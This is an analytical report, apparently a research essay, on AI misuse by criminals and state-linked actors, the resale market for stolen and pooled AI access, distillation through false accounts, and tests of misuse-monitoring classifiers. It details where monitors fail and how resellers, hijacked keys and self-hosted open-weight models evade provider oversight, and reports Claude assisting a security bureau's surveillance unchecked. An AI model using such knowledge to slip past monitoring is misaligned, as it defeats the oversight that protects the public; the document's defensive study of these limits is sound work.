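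Responders have never relied on skill alone to identify attackers. GTG-20006 rebuilds its tools, a practice that could make groups harder to recognise by their malware, because two versions of a program may share less code than before. The choice of targets should remain a more reliable clue, since an AI model can't make drone designs useful to a gang that trades in stolen payment cards. That supports Anthropic's point about intent, as long as the attacker chose the targets on the state's behalf.

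A criminal's intent is a poor guide to whether an intelligence service secretly benefits from the crime. Someone who steals passenger records usually wants money, whether or not an intelligence officer asked for them, so investigators who sort cases by intent will classify the theft as crime either way. AI makes this worse by letting criminals reach targets they previously couldn't, so a sophisticated theft from a sensitive organisation no longer prompts investigators to ask who ordered it.

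AI developers are better placed than incident responders to identify hackers because they have evidence besides the skill of the hacking. Anthropic recognised the Chinese contractors by their document templates and vocabulary, and linked the Russian group to a known one partly by its targets.

### Google's criminal zero-day

Google Threat Intelligence Group can see both the AI misuse and the break-ins in some operations, because it draws on abuse of Gemini, Google's own model, and on intrusions that Mandiant's responders investigate. In May 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that criminals had developed a zero-day exploit, the first that the group's analysts believed was developed with AI.

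Several well-known criminal groups planned together to attack many victims at once. Their exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The tool's login check relied on an unsafe exception that its programmer had written into the code. An attacker still needed a valid username and password, which criminals can buy. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

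Google's analysts have high confidence that the criminals used a model to find the flaw and write the exploit, though they don't believe it was Gemini. The analysts had no prompts to read, so they judged by the script, which contained long, textbook-style explanatory notes and an official-looking severity score that the model had made up.

Those leftovers are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. To argue that a model found it, the analysts rely on the type of flaw. Ordinary automated testing looks for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so it would tend to miss a mistaken exception in the logic, while language models are good at noticing when code contradicts its purpose. The argument is plausible, but human researchers find such mistakes too.

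Google Threat Intelligence Group reports no state customer for the exploit, and the plan for mass exploitation suggests that the groups meant to use it themselves. Mass exploitation would also have made the exploit useless to spies, because the software's maker fixes a flaw once thousands of victims have been attacked through it.

State hackers have also been doing similar work themselves. Google's analysts saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. A Chinese group looking for weaknesses in routers told Gemini to act as an expert on router security. Services that can do this have less need to buy from criminals, as expected if AI makes hacking skill easier to acquire. Google does not report whether they have bought less.

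### Whose misuse gets published

Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, Russia or Iran, so a user there breaks the rules by logging in and may attract attention for that reason. A contractor in a permitted country who does similar work for his own government doesn't attract attention this way. This skews the developers' lists of culprits towards adversaries of the United States. But Anthropic also describes an influence operation that it links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and a surveillance platform that it ties to S2T, a commercial vendor that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean.

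Careless users are also easier to find and identify. The report names the institutions of the Iranian officials who gave their job titles, but an agent who typed nothing about his employer might appear as an anonymous spammer, or not at all. A user whose employer has a good internal AI system might also be missing. According to OpenAI, the strategy that Chinese operatives described to ChatGPT emphasised running open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI could not tell why the data-centre campaign used American AI.

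The companies have an interest in what they publish. Their reports reassure governments and customers that they are monitoring misuse. Anthropic ends its section on biology by arguing for trusted access, which is also its own policy for its strongest models. OpenAI reported on a campaign against data centre projects that its business depends on, although it acknowledged that most of the posts got little or no response.

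AI developers have an interest in how their misuse reports are received, so it helps to look for outside checks. Some exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank in Israel, the International Burke Institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that at least three of the council's current and former experts appeared on the institute's website and that none had heard of the institute. Anthropic's findings about S2T match a brochure that Forbidden Stories journalists had found in leaked Colombian military files three years earlier.

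Anthropic cites no comparable check on the Malian platform, the two Chinese contractors or the Changsha group, and nobody outside the company can read the conversations. Some of what it publishes is more believable because it goes against the company's interest. For instance, it admits that across many sessions Claude complied with one Chinese security bureau's requests for help with surveillance, and that no safeguard intervened.

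Other cases may stay private because governments find them useful. The companies pass intelligence to governments, and a government that learned of a criminal working for a foreign service might want to watch him for a while. This is speculation, but it would delay publication of the kind of case missing from the reports.

### No documented sale from a criminal to a spy service

Three recent reports, from Google (May 2026), OpenAI (June 2026) and Anthropic (September 2026), document contractors' work for states, but none documents a criminal's AI-assisted product reaching an intelligence service. The Malian platform is the strongest example of contractor work, because Anthropic names both the product and the service that received it. The Changsha group might turn out to be an example of contractor work, of a criminal's product reaching an intelligence service, or of neither.

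The criminal cases in the reports involve attempts to make money. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates wanted ransoms. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI closed accounts connected with romance and investment fraud in Poipet, Cambodia. Neither company reported a state customer. There may have been none, and for most frauds that is by far the most likely explanation.

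The absence of reported cases is harder to interpret for thefts and exploits, because contractors and criminals leave different records. A state contractor puts ministries' names in his prompts, copies their templates and asks the model to improve his progress reports. A criminal who sells to an intelligence officer needs only the stolen file, and can arrange the sale on a messaging app that the AI company never sees.

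A case becomes public only if the company catches the account, finds the state client in its records and decides to publish. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company catches half of all such accounts. Among those it catches, it finds the client in half of the contractors' records but only one in twenty of the criminals', and it publishes 30% of the cases where it has found a client. A contractor's case would then have a 7.5% chance of becoming public, and a criminal's case 0.75%.

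If there were 20 real cases of each kind, and each became public independently of the others, the chance that at least one contractor case became public would be 79%, compared with 14% for criminal cases. The public would probably learn of contractors but not criminals, even though both were equally common. With 400 criminal cases, the chance that at least one became public would rise to 95%. On these assumptions, the lack of public criminal cases is fairly strong evidence against hundreds of such deals but almost no evidence against twenty.

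The one in twenty is the most uncertain of these figures. It would be higher if officers tended to give criminals written instructions, which they then pasted into a model, and lower if states mostly bought data already for sale. One hint comes from court records, which show that less than 1% of Karim Baratov's jobs came from his FSB client. If he had used a model, even a complete log would have contained very few prompts connected with the state, and they would have looked like all the others.

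Finding evidence that criminals are not working with intelligence services would take a different kind of search. A developer could review the accounts of criminals it has already banned and compare their targets, in chronological order, with those of known intelligence services. If the criminals never shifted towards those services' targets, that would be evidence against tasking. It would not be evidence against criminals selling what they stole afterwards, which only the buyer, the seller or somebody watching the market could reveal.

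## The market in stolen and resold access to AI models

Security firms, academics and journalists spent much of 2026 studying the trade in access to AI models. An intelligence officer who wanted resold access would have to buy it in this market. Much of the trade is open, so outsiders can compare prices and test what sellers deliver.

### From a stolen key to a cheap subscription

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a study by Qian that ChinaTalk published in May 2026, describes the market as a chain in which most people own one or two links and never deal with the rest.

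The chain starts with suppliers, who obtain accounts. Some open them in bulk under false names or pay with stolen cards. Others hijack existing accounts or collect free trial credits (Kirk 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*). Thieves also take API keys, most often ones that customers accidentally left in public code, apps or websites, according to Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the criminal group UNC6780 collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. In March 2026 the group claimed to have tampered with LiteLLM, a popular program that connects software to several companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks this may have exposed many victims' AI keys.

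Some of the supply isn't stolen. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes people who buy start-ups' unused AI credits and resell them. One broker told Lenhard that a single account could spend $100,000 a day.

A pool operator puts many accounts or keys behind one server. The server forwards each customer's request to the AI company through one of the accounts and passes back the answer. Resellers sell the access to programmers, firms and smaller resellers. If the AI company closes one operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian thinks a replacement can be running within hours.

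Criminals also buy access for their own attacks. The security firm Sophos saw forum members offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. On another forum, a seller offered an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 computers, but the security firm Bitsight could not verify this (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*).

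Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who used to break into hotel-booking and financial technology companies. In one of those thefts, the hacker took about 26 gigabytes of data and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The hacker then turned to the AI industry and tricked one vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, including keys for several providers' models. The hacker immediately began using the stolen keys to run attacks. In another campaign from the same servers, about thirty AI companies were attacked in roughly four days.

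The hacker GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic reports no link to a state. But a well-staffed intelligence service would probably pay most for an unreleased model, since it can already get older models in other ways. If the hacker had succeeded, the obvious next step would have been to look for a buyer.

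### Prices and scale

Victims often learn about the theft from their bills. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, 2026) puts the cost of hijacked model access at hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports from the same research that charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day. In one incident, intruders made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. In another, a reseller shifted almost $1 million of costs to a victim company while selling its own customers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month.

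Qian found that Chinese transfer stations usually charged 70 to 90% less than the official price. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found even lower prices a month later. The ten cheapest of the 49 services on Lenhard's list sold at 94 to 98% off. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, about $60. Some criminals charge more, perhaps because their customers have fewer sellers. The news site Techzine reports that one operation resold hijacked access at 40 to 60% below retail, and that researchers who set up decoy systems to study the operation recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026.

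Google found that the average price of an AI account in underground markets more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief. Kasada, a security company, counted 3,845 paid AI accounts sold per day in the first quarter on the criminal marketplaces it monitors, up from six a day three months earlier. The direction of that change is more believable than its size, because a 640-fold rise in one quarter may partly reflect how Kasada counts.

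Nobody has a reliable count of the sellers. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to American models. Feldman's Lawfare investigation, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that such sellers advertise openly on Telegram and the shopping site Taobao and use accounts registered abroad. A news report by Markovic (2026) puts the number of servers that relay requests for users in China at 80,000 in its headline and "over 10,800" in its summary. The two figures may count different things, but they leave the size of the market uncertain.

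Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, also saw payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rise in the days after American companies released new models. It could not confirm why. The rise could have come from programmers who wanted to try the new models, companies that wanted to copy them, or both.

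### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

A customer can't see which model answers a request. A reseller could charge for an expensive model, send the request to a cheaper one and put the expensive model's name on the reply.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tried to measure how often this happens. They examined the 2,113 papers with public code from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of these projects, 92 had used language models through an API, and 21 of those had used at least one unofficial service. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search whenever they found a new service. In total, they found 17 unofficial services and 187 papers that had relied on them.

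They tested three of the services directly, choosing popular ones that offered a wide range of models. On each, they tried the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In one kind of test, they put the same questions to the official and unofficial versions and compared the scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% of the questions right on a medical benchmark through Google's own service, and about 37% through each of the three unofficial ones.

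The other kind of test is called fingerprinting. Language models differ in their wording, so a program trained on answers from many known models can estimate which one wrote a given answer. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed this test. In another three, the answers were unusually far from the official model's.

The 46% figure doesn't measure how often resellers cheat customers, because fingerprinting gives probabilities and a faulty or unstable service can also produce odd answers. Zhang and colleagues say a model was substituted only where the fingerprint matched a specific other model, and they don't claim to know what the sellers intended. They also warn against applying the results to the 14 services they didn't test. Qian overstates the evidence by describing the study as an audit of all 17. Because the search for services began with academic papers, it may have missed sellers who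 deal mainly with criminals.

The team found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services had shut down by the time the team wrote up its results.

### What an intelligence service would be buying

Poor reliability would make resold access less attractive to a state. In the earlier invented example, a job cost 39 units if the service's own staff used AI through a criminal's account and 52 if they used it under the service's own cover. The 39 units assumed that the criminal supplied the model he promised. If in 11 cases out of 24 he supplied a weaker one, which cut the cost of the work by 50% instead of 80%, the expected cost would rise by about 14 units to 53, slightly more than using AI under the service's own cover. A service with no other way to use AI would still spend far less than the 132 units its staff would cost without it.

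Officers might not notice the switch. Qian says customers tend to suspect a switch only when a complex task goes badly, and can't easily prove it. If a model finds no flaws in a piece of software, the officer can't tell whether the software is sound or the model is weak.

Some resellers steal from their customers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude. Anthropic found that customers' requests went to a different model, and that the software customers installed stole their Anthropic logins. The group sold the logins to other resellers. An intelligence officer who bought from the group would have installed the same software.

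An honest reseller would hide the officer's name from the AI company but could still read everything he typed. Several Chinese developers have said that the cheapest services make their real profit from customers' saved conversations, which are useful for training other models. Qian could not verify how systematically operators sell them. Anthropic has since reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude and trained on them. It also reported that MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, ran a reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. Because the reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the conversations.

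An officer's questions could end up in a company's training data. A Chinese officer might tolerate this if the company were Chinese, because his government could probably make it keep quiet. A Russian or Iranian officer who used the same reseller would be giving details of his work to a foreign company.

State hackers have other ways to get access to AI models. Google's analysts saw two China-linked groups, UNC6201 and UNC5673, trying out publicly available software for opening or pooling AI accounts, so the groups may have been setting up their own supply of accounts. UNC5673 has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, reports that Google suspects another Chinese group, UNC6508, of running AI models inside cloud systems it had already broken into. Techzine adds that these were open-weight models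 and that the group was avoiding the monitoring that comes with commercial ones. Skilled criminals also seem to be moving toward open-weight models, mentions of which rose sharply between February and August 2026 on the forums Bitsight followed.

Resellers would therefore suit officers best for work that needs a frontier model but reveals little, such as looking for flaws in widely used software. This is an inference from the risks, and no published case shows an intelligence service choosing a reseller for this reason.

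### Distillation through false accounts

The largest known users of false accounts are Chinese AI companies, which use them for distillation. Fox News reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
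|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

At the peak of its campaign, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, but it competes with them.

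People who follow the trade disagree about how much the Chinese state has to do with it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents distillation as part of an effort by the Communist Party and Chinese developers to get around American controls on advanced chips. Qian had argued the month before that the White House and Anthropic misunderstood the resale trade when they described it as a tool that a few AI laboratories had designed for distillation. Both could be partly right. A company can use distillation to improve its model without an official ordering it, and the laboratories could have started using a market that already existed.

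The state can benefit either way, because its agencies can use the finished model. This is close to the fourth route, in which someone uses a frontier model to make a tool that the state then obtains. Closing the false accounts afterwards doesn't remove what the new model has learned. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model, and that its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop the practice.

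Alibaba worked mainly through two pools of false accounts. After Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from Alibaba's competitors DeepSeek and Xiaomi, most likely because all three companies bought access from the same operators.

### Secret work that reached Claude by accident

Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded to Claude some of the requests that customers had sent to the companies' own models, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. Over ten days it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 false accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

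One user whose requests reached Claude this way probably had links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. The user had footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA sites, and asked Kimi whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers that it was passing on their requests.

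DeepSeek forwarded to Claude the requests of an IT operator who was handling the data of a Russian agency linked to the Ministry of Defence. The requests contained working logins for a Russian government database. DeepSeek also passed on the work of engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police. One of their tools used national ID numbers to compare citizens' movements with police records.

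Apparently none of these people meant to use Claude, so their cases don't show that states seek out resold access. The benefit may also have been small. The PLA-linked user would otherwise have had an answer from Kimi, so the gain was only whatever Claude did better.

But the cases show how far the name on an account can be from the person who benefits. Anthropic's nominal user for a request like the camera query was probably an invented person in Singapore or Japan. A proxy network ran the account, Moonshot used the network, and Moonshot's customer had the footage. If that customer was working for the PLA, the beneficiary was four steps from the nominal user. Even honest answers from everyone in the chain might not have revealed the connection, because the customer would have believed he was using Kimi and said so.

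Anthropic presumably identified these users from what they sent. A state that relies on intermediaries can lose secrets this way, even if it has decided to avoid American companies. In the Russian case, logins for a government database reached an American company that says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate.

### Who shares a pool

Moonshot's network carried requests from a company collecting training data, from its ordinary customers and from a user with probable military links. In one of the same report's biology cases, a Claude account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory. A reviewer who assumed the account had a single user would have found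 its activity very confusing.

Criminals and fraudsters use the same kind of service. GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio, relied on Chinese resellers to run more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas on its apps chatted with at least 25,000 people, who had been told the service was fully human.

The evidence for shared pools of accounts is strongest for companies and weakest for intelligence services. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi used some of the same accounts, and a state-associated laboratory shared a single account with a dozen strangers. No published case shows a criminal gang and an intelligence service using the same pool. This has probably happened, since resellers have little reason to ask customers who they are, but this is an inference.

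This makes some familiar warning signs less useful. A false name or a stolen card shows that someone in the resale chain is dishonest, but the end customer may be an ordinary user, such as a student.

### Ordinary buyers

The most natural objection is that the market exists for ordinary people. Qian says the customers include students, technology workers and hobbyists, but bases this on informal conversations. The 187 papers that Zhang and colleagues found are firmer evidence, because most of their authors work at institutions in places such as China, where official access is restricted.

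Buyers seem to use resellers to save money as well as to get around restrictions. On the criminal forums that Bitsight studied, a reseller sold GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, at $0.053 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $1.12 from the official service. Because GLM is Chinese, its buyers don't need a reseller to get around an American ban. So even if Anthropic and OpenAI opened their services to China, many customers would probably stay with their resellers because the official prices are several times higher.

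Most buyers are probably individuals, but it's less clear that individuals account for most of the use. A busy programmer who makes 100 requests on each of 65 working days over three months would make 6,500 in all. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would equal the work of about 23,000 programmers. One company could therefore account for a large share of a pool's traffic even if nearly all the pool's customers were individuals.

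Ordinary customers do not make the market less useful to a spy. If one customer in a thousand worked for an intelligence service, an investigator who treated the use of a reseller as evidence of spying would be wrong 99.9% of the time. If the AI provider closed the reseller's pool of accounts, the spy would lose access along with the other customers, but could look for another seller the same day.

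## Tests of misuse monitoring and the problem of identifying the beneficiary

A provider can close a reseller's pool of accounts once it recognises that somebody is breaking its rules, without learning who was using them. To find out whether an intelligence service was among the customers, it has to work out whom each customer was working for. Developers have built and tested their monitoring mostly to detect rule-breaking, which is easier.

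### How monitoring works

For most traffic, the only check is a classifier, a program that scores each exchange (a prompt and its answer) for signs of harm. Some classifiers run while the model is writing, so they can stop an answer partway through. Providers can also review weeks of an account's exchanges together and link accounts that share payment details, devices or network addresses. Human investigators then read selected conversations and compare them with evidence from other sources.

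Anthropic describes its investigators as a safety net for harm that its standard detection misses. According to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI usually responds to a harmful prompt with a warning or refusal and bans people only for egregious behaviour. Its trained staff also review chats that other people report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that some of these checks may also suit firms that build products on a model. Those firms can often tell their customers apart when the model's provider can't.

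### Tests of classifiers

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested commercial misuse-detection products and found none of them reliable. General-purpose models did relatively well when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet still answered 30% of the prompts it had correctly classified as harmful.

Newer systems are much better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more computing power. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second check. Because the first classifier can't refuse anything by itself, its false alarms only use extra computing time. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor, so 10 million exchanges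 would produce 5,000 flags instead of 38,000. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the system, and none got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

Those questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hacking is harder to judge, because a security team testing its own network asks for much the same things as an intruder. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the AI developer Reflection AI, tested a hacking classifier that reads the model's internal calculations instead of its words. The test used 6,282 recorded sessions that a language model had divided into passages and labelled harmful or harmless. The classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The classifier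 also raised a false alarm in 5.44% of the harmless sessions, many of which were challenging cases. Among 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 0.56%.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had used successfully against their model. The classifier would have cut the attacker's success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, although at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacker had never faced the classifier, and a criminal who could try again after each refusal might do better.

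False alarms are also unevenly distributed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of general chemistry questions and 26% of advanced ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. In hacking, false alarms would probably affect professional defenders most, because they ask the most technical questions.

A flag is most useful if it comes after evidence of misuse appears and before the damage is done. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 invented sessions. With false alarms allowed on 10% of harmless sessions, most set-ups caught 78 to 96% of the sessions in which a user was pursuing a harmful goal. But the first alarm came between the AI agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 14 to 50% of those sessions.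 Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm.

Most monitors also flagged 28 to 48% of sessions in which the model refused at the first harmful step. Neither the user nor a state behind the user gains anything from a refused request, but the flag could still send the user's conversations to a human reviewer.

### Tests on whole accounts and groups of accounts

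Harm is harder to detect when it is spread over many harmless-looking requests. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared several monitors on 336 test scenarios. One that judged each session separately was right 96.2% of the time when it raised an alarm, but caught only 44.6% of the harmful cases. The paper's own method, which keeps a running record of what the model has produced for each user, caught 75%.

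Such a record treats each account as one person. A reseller's account may carry work for a dozen customers, so a monitor could combine harmless work from different people and infer a plan that none of them had.

Providers usually link accounts through payment, network and device details. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, asked how much a provider could learn from users' questions alone if those details revealed nothing. Khilar mixed real chat traffic with queries from 50 simulated accounts that were jointly distilling a model. In the final test, on 17 weeks of data not used to design the detection method, the method caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost none.

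The test was easier than real life because the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of each sample, while on a service with 100,000 accounts they would be 0.05%. Khilar found no workable detector once the campaign's share fell to 2.5%. Innocent groups can also set off the alarm. A few simulated accounts running the same standard maths test, as a customer comparing models might, did so in about 80% of weeks. A pool that passes on real customers' requests may look exactly like ordinary users.

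The method did much better when it was given 30% of a campaign's accounts to start with. It then found 96 to 100% of the whole campaign, although Khilar set the thresholds using knowledge that a provider wouldn't have. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that connections between accounts reveal coordination that text alone doesn't. Investigators who have found a few of a reseller's accounts some other way might therefore find many of the rest.

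None of these studies tested human investigators, and the developers' misuse reports don't show how many cases their investigators missed.

### Signals of a hidden beneficiary

All these tests cover only whether a use is harmful, not whom it serves. A perfect classifier for hacking would give the same score to a ransomware affiliate working for himself and one working for an intelligence officer.

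Investigators have to infer the beneficiary from other signs. A false flag, a clue planted to make another party look responsible, can mislead them. Resold AI access can also mislead them, because a clue in a reseller's account may come from any of its customers.

The choice of targets is probably the best sign of who benefits. Anthropic describes a group that compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals in Asia, Presbyterian leaders in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members. The list closely matches the concerns of the Chinese bodies that manage religious affairs, and it is hard to think of a commercial buyer for all of the dossiers. A criminal could add a few ministries to his list to look like a spy, but keeping that up for months would take time he could spend making money.

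Overlapping interests probably cause errors more often. A Bangladeshi fake-news operator's stories sometimes suited India, but Anthropic found no evidence that any state directed or funded them. The target list in a reseller's account may combine several customers' interests and so not match those of any one customer.

Official report formats can point to the beneficiary, but they are easy to copy. A Chinese state security bureau used Claude to fill in government templates every day, and Iranian propagandists left their institutions' branding in document footers. However, a commercial vendor's platform wrote Arabic briefings in the style of government communications, which suggested what sort of customer the vendor had in mind but did not show that any government had bought the product. If an account serves several customers, a template is evidence about only one of them.

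Payment would be excellent evidence of who benefits, but the provider usually sees only who pays for the account, and a state that pays a criminal for stolen files will do so elsewhere. Users sometimes mention their funders, as the Russian drone freelancers did, but they may be boasting or trying to mislead. If a user has stolen an API key or bought access through a reseller, the account details identify the key's rightful owner or the reseller instead.

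Regular working patterns can suggest a bureaucracy, and Anthropic took the daily volume of one Chinese briefing operation as a sign of one. But groups outside government can look bureaucratic too. A network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an approval committee, formal reviews and repeated references to a contract. Criminals can also keep office hours, or work to another country's schedule. When many customers share an account, their routines blend together.

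An outside tip is valuable because it doesn't depend on the account's records. All Eyes on Wagner's reporting, for example, independently confirmed who was behind the Russian network in the Central African Republic. But an informant may be a rival or a government with its own motives, or may have been fooled by a false flag. A tip about a reseller may also identify the person who ran the account instead of the customer who used it.

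People can lie about who they are more easily than about what they need, so details that the work requires deserve more weight than anything a user says about himself. One user claimed to work for an American defence manufacturer but worked through many drafts of a Chinese-language proposal for an anti-torpedo weapon for China's navy. A Russian procurement manager drafted emails that described the buyer as a research organisation but asked suppliers to deliver to Russia. Even with these details, Anthropic could not tie the torpedo work to a specific organisation.

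### Why most state flags would be wrong

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare enough. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of the interruptions are justified, but if one in 10,000 is an attack, only 0.9% of them are justified.

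The share of a detector's alerts that are correct also depends on how closely the harmless cases resemble attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector on data in which 2% of cases were attacks. When the remaining cases were plainly harmless, 11.7% of its alerts were correct, but when they resembled attacks, only 3.9% were. Finding criminals who serve a state is closer to the second, harder task, because other criminals do much the same things.

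In an example with invented numbers, a provider has 10 million accounts. Criminals hold 2,000 of them, and 40 of those serve a state. The provider's monitor catches 80% of the criminal accounts and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. The provider then runs a second test on every flagged account, using signs such as targets and report formats. This test recognises 70% of the flagged accounts that serve a state and wrongly links 5% of the others to a state.

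| | Criminals serving a state | Other criminals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 40 | 1,960 | 9,998,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 32 | 1,568 | About 1,000 |
| Flagged by both tests | About 22 | About 78 | About 50 |

The second test flags about 150 accounts, of which only 22, or 15%, serve a state. Another 50 belong to people who have done nothing wrong. It also misses 18 of the 40 accounts that serve a state.

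If investigators first cleared every innocent user, the share of state flags that were correct would rise only to 22%, because ordinary criminals would still outnumber the state's helpers. If 400 of the 2,000 criminals served a state, 66% of the state flags from the same tests would be correct. So few of these relationships become public that nobody knows the real number, or how far to trust such a flag.

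The assumed false-positive rate of 0.01% is also optimistic. Alfano and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. If the monitor wrongly flagged innocent accounts at that rate, fewer than one in 100 of its state flags would be correct.

If the provider required another equally accurate test to agree, the share of correct state flags would rise from 15% to 71%, but the provider would find only about 16 of the 40. These figures hold only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Targets and report formats appear in the same prompts, so one forger could fake both, and an outside tip would usually be a better check.

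### When to block and when to tell a government

A provider can act on the harm without identifying who benefits. In the example, about 62% of the accounts that the monitor flags belong to criminals. The provider can refuse a request at once and have someone check the account before banning it. Banning all 1,600 criminals would close 32 of the 40 accounts that serve a state, while waiting for evidence of a state link would close only 22. Searches for software flaws remain harder to judge by their harm.

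Telling a government that someone serves a foreign state is much more serious, because a mistake could lead to surveillance or arrest. An intelligence agency might welcome leads that are right 15% of the time, but in the example about 128 people would come under false suspicion. The provider could report a theft to the police on evidence of the theft alone, but it should claim a state link only when it has evidence about the beneficiary, preferably including some from outside the account. It should also state its confidence in that link.

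Widening an investigation requires the same kind of evidence. Staff looking for a spy may examine the accounts of everyone who used the same reseller, and most of those people have probably done nothing wrong beyond buying cheap access.

### The privacy objection

Looking for a beneficiary means reading more of users' conversations, including those of innocent users. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on psychological harm, warns that checking flags by hand exposes private conversations to reviewers, and that a detection is not evidence about an individual. In the example, reviewers who opened every flagged account would read the conversations of about 1,000 innocent people.

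A search for hidden beneficiaries would also flag people such as journalists investigating Russian drone factories, who ask about some of the same places as spies. If people knew that such questions could put them under review, some would stop asking. Keeping more conversations for longer also creates a collection that an intelligence service would want to steal.

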